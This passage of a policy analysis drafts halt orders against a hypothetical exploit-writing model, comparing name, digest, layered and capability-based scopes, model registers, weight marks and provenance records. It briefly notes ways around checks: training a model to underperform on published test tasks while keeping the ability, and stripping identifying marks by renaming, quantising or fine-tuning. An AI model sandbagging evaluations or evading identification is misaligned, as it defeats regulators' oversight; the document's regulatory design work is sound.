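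An annex should name the lineage test, the unrelated models used for comparison and the score that counts as a match. A fair procedure could then have four steps:

1. The regulator runs the test and has the burden of showing a match.
2. It sends the holder a notice with the score and the method.
3. The holder has 14 days to show from training records that the model has another origin, or to submit it for the exploit test.
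4. If the holder does neither, the regulator may treat the model as a derivative and penalise any use after the notice.

In the third step, the burden moves to the holder because the developer is best placed to know how it made the model. The developer's records are also hard to replace. According to the 2026 paper *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a software company can in principle regenerate its build logs by building the program again, but training involves randomness, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account. This calls for caution, because an honest hobbyist who kept no records cannot produce them later. That person can use the exploit test instead, and the regulator should offer to run it free for small developers.

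Any minimum share for merges is somewhat arbitrary, but without one the order could cover a merge that is 1% Heron 4 and has none of its exploit-writing ability.

### Distilled copies

An order should not prohibit distilled copies of Heron 4 as a class, because distillation tests miss too many copies and their error rates are too uncertain. The annex for distilled copies should start empty. The regulator can add a model if it tests positive for distillation, scores high on the exploit test, and there is evidence that its developer collected Heron 4's answers. Each entry should give the model's own name, identifiers and digests, so that a holder can look it up without judging whether it was distilled from Heron 4.

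Proof of distillation matters where the regulator can only extend an existing order to copies. If the law lets the regulator halt any dangerous model and the exploit test shows that the student is dangerous, that proof is unnecessary, and a separate order against the student would be simpler.

### What people may use instead

Like EASA's July directive on the A320, the order should prohibit a fixed list of versions and services but allow acceptable replacements to be added over time. It can permit Heron 3 immediately and later permit any version or service that scores 10% or less on the exploit test.

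The June letter left these matters open. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what the criteria were for rescinding the requirement, who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, and on what timeline. An order can name that official and set a deadline for the decision, such as ten working days after Northmere submits a new version.

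It should also fix the number of test attempts, since a score is only an estimate. If a model's true success rate is *p* and inspectors make *n* independent attempts, the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a true rate of 10% and 100 attempts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. Two honest laboratories could easily measure 7% and 13%. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Heron 3, at 8%, might fail a short test by chance, while Heron 4, at 80%, would fail any version of it.

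Inspectors should keep some test tasks secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on published ones without removing the ability. An approval for a hosted service should list the safeguards that inspectors tested and require Northmere to report any change to them.

### Doubts and amendments

Some holders will still be unsure whether the order covers their model. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the AI Diffusion Rule let a company classify its own model, with the help of Commerce's guidance or technical opinions from two government bodies, or ask Commerce to classify it. A halt order could offer a similar ruling with a deadline. A holder who suspends the model while waiting should not be penalized for asking.

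Each amendment should have a number and a date and reprint the whole annex, so that readers never have to combine several letters to work out the current scope. Amendments also have to be public. The government had not disclosed the June order when Just Security wrote about it, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

### Three drafts for Heron 4

The name-only draft has one sentence:

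> No person may operate, supply or give access to any model offered under the name "Heron 4" or the identifier "heron-latest".

So does the digest-only draft:

> No person may operate, supply or give access to any model whose weight files match the SHA-256 digests in Annex 1.

The layered draft combines several kinds of identification:

> 1. This order applies to the model that Northmere released as Heron 4 on 1 October 2026, whatever it is now called. On that date, the identifiers "heron-4" and "heron-latest" selected it. Annex 1 lists the digests of its weight files.
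> 2. This order also applies to:
>    (a) any model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise altering Heron 4's weights, directly or through other models, except a merge in which Heron 4's share is below 20%;
>    (b) any later model that Northmere develops from the same pre-training run;
>    (c) any distilled copy listed in Annex 2.
> 3. If the lineage test in Annex 3 matches a model to Heron 4, the regulator may notify the model's holder. Unless the holder shows within 14 days that the model has another origin, the regulator may treat it as a derivative. Penalties under paragraph 2(a) apply only to a holder who knows of the link or has received notice.
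> 4. No person may operate, supply or give access to a model covered by this order, except a version or service listed in Annex 4. The regulator must add to that annex any version or service that scores 10% or less on the test in Annex 5. This order does not apply to Heron 3.
> 5. The regulator must answer a written question about scope within ten working days and publish the answer. Only a published, dated amendment can change an annex.

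Ten cases show how the drafts differ. The score is the share of attempts that produce a working exploit, and a model above 10% counts as dangerous. A dangerous product is "reached" if the draft stops it and "missed" if it doesn't. A harmless product is "wrongly caught" if the draft stops it and "left alone" if it doesn't.

| Case | Score | Name only | Digest only | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
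| Renamed copy: a stranger uploads the same files as "Kestrel" | 80% | Missed | Reached | Reached |
| Moved alias: "heron-latest" now selects Heron 3 | 8% | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Left alone |
| Quantised file: a new 4-bit copy, still called Heron 4 | 76% | Reached | Missed | Reached |
| Light fine-tune: a poetry model called "Stanza" | 78% | Missed | Missed | Reached |
| 10% merge: a tenth Heron 4, the rest a harmless model, under a new name | 6% | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
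| Distilled student: another company's model, "Wren" | 55% | Missed | Missed | Missed until listed |
| Next version: Heron 5, from the same pre-training run | 82% | Missed | Missed | Reached |
| Changed classifier: Northmere's service now blocks the jailbreak | 3% | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught until approved |
| Unrelated model with the same ability: "Osprey 2" | 81% | Missed | Missed | Missed |
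| Private copy abroad: a foreign company runs files it downloaded earlier | 80% | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The name-only and digest-only drafts each cover a different one of the seven dangerous products. The layered draft covers four, and a fifth once the regulator lists Wren.

The layered draft's score is partly due to the choice of cases. If the 10% merge had scored 50%, the draft would have missed it. Lowering the minimum share to 5% would cover such a merge, but it would also cover the harmless merge in the table, whose holder would then need an exemption. The draft also covers Heron 5 only because Northmere built that model from the same pre-training run. A Heron 5 built from a new run could be just as dangerous without being covered.

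All three texts describe the private copy abroad, which has the original name and digests, but a regulator can normally bind only people within its jurisdiction. In the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce tried to go further by claiming authority over certain weights produced abroad in facilities that used advanced chips under US control. Even that rule would not have helped with Heron 4, because it did not control published weights.

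Officials could write the name-only draft in an hour, but the layered draft takes longer because it needs a lineage test with a tested threshold, an exploit test and staff to answer questions. In an emergency, a regulator could reasonably send Northmere a short order on the first day, with the model's name, dated identifiers and digests, and replace it with the layered order a few weeks later. Since Heron 4's weights are public, the regulator should also give hubs the digests on the first day so they can take down exact copies.

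### Scope by capability

A fourth draft could omit Heron 4 and prohibit "any model or service that scores more than 10% on the test in Annex 5". This rule would handle the ten cases better than the first three drafts. Except for the copy abroad, it would cover every dangerous product, including Osprey 2, and none of the three harmless ones.

There are also principled arguments for a capability rule. Heron 4 and Osprey 2 are equally dangerous to the public, and a capability rule treats their developers equally. The House members asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions" Commerce was drawing among advanced models, and the text of an order that names one company's product contains no answer. Sun and colleagues note that laws on fast-changing technology should describe what a system does instead of how it works, and that under ISO 704, an international terminology standard, a list of instances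 is not an adequate definition. Nobody can escape a capability rule by renaming a file or altering a few weights.

A holder cannot tell from the text whether the rule applies. The owner of a Robinson R44 can look for the helicopter's model name in an airworthiness directive, but someone who has downloaded a poetry model would have to run an exploit test on it. If each test cost $100, checking the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face would cost $290 million. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, so two careful laboratories could disagree about a model near the threshold, and a penalty would be hard to defend.

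The White House adopted a capability test ten days before the June order. Its executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers could not apply a classified benchmark themselves, though the order allows officials to share assessments with them. That is tolerable in the voluntary scheme the order set up, but it would be a poor basis for fining someone.

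Other definitions compare a model with its competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition is useful for choosing which companies to audit, but a halt order that used it would stop covering a dangerous model once that model fell more than a year behind the best, even though the model itself had not changed.

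Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the export control list, instead of sending letters to single companies. Every developer would then know the thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how hard such parameters are to choose, since they have to be a compromise between the quality that matters and what officials can measure.

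The AI Diffusion Rule shows how complicated this can become. As the National Law Review explains, the rule did not control published weights. It controlled a model derived from them only if the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or more than 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would have been

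0.25 × 4 × 10²⁶ = 10²⁶

A fine-tune using 10²² operations would be 10,000 times too small to reach the threshold. The rule also exempted closed models that took fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold rose whenever someone published a larger one. A developer therefore needed to know a competitor's training figures to classify its own model. Commerce told its staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, so it was never tested in practice.

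The regulator should decide whether to issue or lift an order based on what models can do, but the order should identify them by name or digest so that each holder can check whether it applies to them. The regulator should run the same exploit test on Heron 4, Osprey 2 and other likely models, name each one that fails, and publish the results to show why it chose those models. Similarly, the FAA issues a directive because of an unsafe condition, but the directive lists the aircraft it covers. However, this approach leaves a dangerous model in use until someone tests it.

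### A register of models

The layered draft depends on information, such as digests and identifiers, that the regulator may be unable to get or check during an emergency. Developers could file this information in a register before release.

The idea has been in circulation for several years. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a proposal that would require developers of large models to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a confidential government registry. Deploying an unregistered model, or using its services, would be unlawful. *AI Model Registries* worked out a design in 2024. Developers would register a model before public release if it exceeded any of several thresholds:

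- 10²⁶ operations in training;
- 10¹⁴ tokens of training data;
- 10¹² active parameters, meaning weights that the model uses at one time;
- 10²³ operations, for a model trained mainly on data from a high-risk field such as cyberattacks, or one shown to make such work easier.

The fourth threshold is useful for covering distilled copies. If Wren took 10²⁴ operations to train, it would fall far below the first threshold, but its ability to write exploits could qualify it under the fourth. A hobbyist's poetry fine-tune would probably never be entered in the register.

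Each entry would include the version's market status, such as whether the developer had recalled it. A halt could appear there on the day it took effect, and the proposal requires business customers to check the register.

Critics object that full paperwork for every variant of a model would burden both the developer and the registry. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was a family of eight models at publication and later grew to at least fifty. *AI Model Registries* proposes letting developers group versions into families. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's most capable member by a set amount, for example 20%, in size, computing power, training data or tests of dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks. It would also need one if it crossed a set score on such a test or came out long after the first registration. Otherwise the developer would file only its name. The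 strictest rule that applied to any member would apply to the whole family, to discourage companies from grouping unrelated models.

The family rule saves work, but a developer could register a version that stayed within all these limits under its name alone, which would not help an inspector identify its files. Developers should still file digests for every version, which software can do automatically.

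Developers also worry that a register could reveal their designs to competitors or give hackers a single place to steal them. Under the Carnegie proposal, the weights and training data would stay with the developer. A register for halt orders could hold even less, since it needs only the version's name, identifiers, digests, parent models and status. Most of that could be published without disclosing how the developer trained the model.

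Open weights are a harder problem, because officials can't use a register to recall copies that people have already downloaded. *AI Model Registries* recommends recording which components of each model are open, so that officials at least know before a crisis whether an order to the developer will be enough. For Heron 4, the record would show that they also had to contact the hubs. Registration before release also gives officials their only chance to test an open model while one company still has all the copies.

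An inspector could use existing registers to find a company but probably not to identify a weight file. New York City's register, which dates from 2019, covers tools used by city agencies. China requires providers of certain algorithms to report their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The EU's register of high-risk systems is mainly a contact directory.

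*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a newspaper report of 4 November that Singapore's government was considering adapting the internet's domain-name system into a register of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The paper itself proposes a legal registry in which each entry has a verifiable identity and a tamper-evident history of changes in ownership or legal status, and compares it with land registration. A halt order would fit naturally into that history. The comparison is imperfect because AI agents, unlike land, can be copied to another country quickly.

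Proposals also differ on who should run a register. *AICID* (2026), a scheme for identifying AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, would use a nonprofit organisation that is funded by membership fees and arbitrates disputes over identifiers. This would protect the register from capture by one company or government. But if a register determines whether a product is lawful, the body running it needs the power to inspect and fine, and *AI Model Registries* recommends direct government control partly for this reason. A private body could still assign the identifiers.

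### Marks on models and records of their parents

Part 45 of the aviation regulations requires a plate on every aircraft, and several proposals would mark AI models similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes training a model to give its name and version when asked what it is, or embedding a distinctive pattern in its weights.

Both marks are less durable than a fireproof plate. A system prompt can tell the model to give another name. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make the watermarks in a model's text undetectable, and it lists more durable marks as an open problem. A law could forbid people to remove marks on purpose, as section 45.13 does for aircraft, but someone who quantises a model to save memory might remove one without knowing it was there. A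 mark can therefore help an inspector recognise a model, but a missing mark doesn't show that the order doesn't apply to it.

For hosted models, the forum post *Safety cases we can check together* proposes putting a hash in the model identifier. Northmere would then offer something like "heron-4-7f3a9c" and would need a new identifier whenever the hashed files changed. Customers would notice a change more easily, but Northmere's servers could still run different weights under the old identifier. To address this, the post proposes placing an identical copy of the model in escrow with a third party and making the model's answers exactly repeatable. A checker could then use the escrowed copy to reproduce the answers. Repeatable answers would require large services to give up some of the randomness and speed they get from processing requests in varying batches.

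Records of parentage would help most with derivatives. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that people who try to trace a model's ancestry run into fragmented registries and undocumented base models. A useful record for Stanza would contain Heron 4's digest, Stanza's own digest, how the model was altered and the date. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends a similar "bill of materials" for models that companies deploy, covering the architecture, data sources, fine-tuning history and later modifications. If hubs stored the parent's digest in a searchable field, a regulator could find every declared child of Heron 4 within minutes.

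Some developers already keep records of this kind. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a five-stage process, from training to evaluation. At each stage, software writes a manifest, stores it beside the files it describes and puts a copy in a central register. Someone who receives the weights can therefore trace their origin even when the register is offline. This is a good pattern for a legal duty because the software writes the records during work the developer already does. However, a later user can still delete the manifest stored with the weights.

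A stricter method makes later changes to the records detectable. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems that hash the data, code, settings and weights and link the hashes to show a model's ancestry. Stanza's record would include the hash of Heron 4's record. If someone later altered Heron 4's record, its hash would no longer match the one in Stanza's. Some of these systems also publish the final hash in a ledger that no single company controls.

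Such a chain proves that nobody changed a record after writing it, but not that the record was true. A developer who fine-tuned Heron 4 could enter Heron 3 as the parent from the start, and only a lineage test or an inspection would reveal the false entry. The regulator should therefore run lineage tests on a random sample of new entries each month, before any halt order gives developers a reason to hide a parent.
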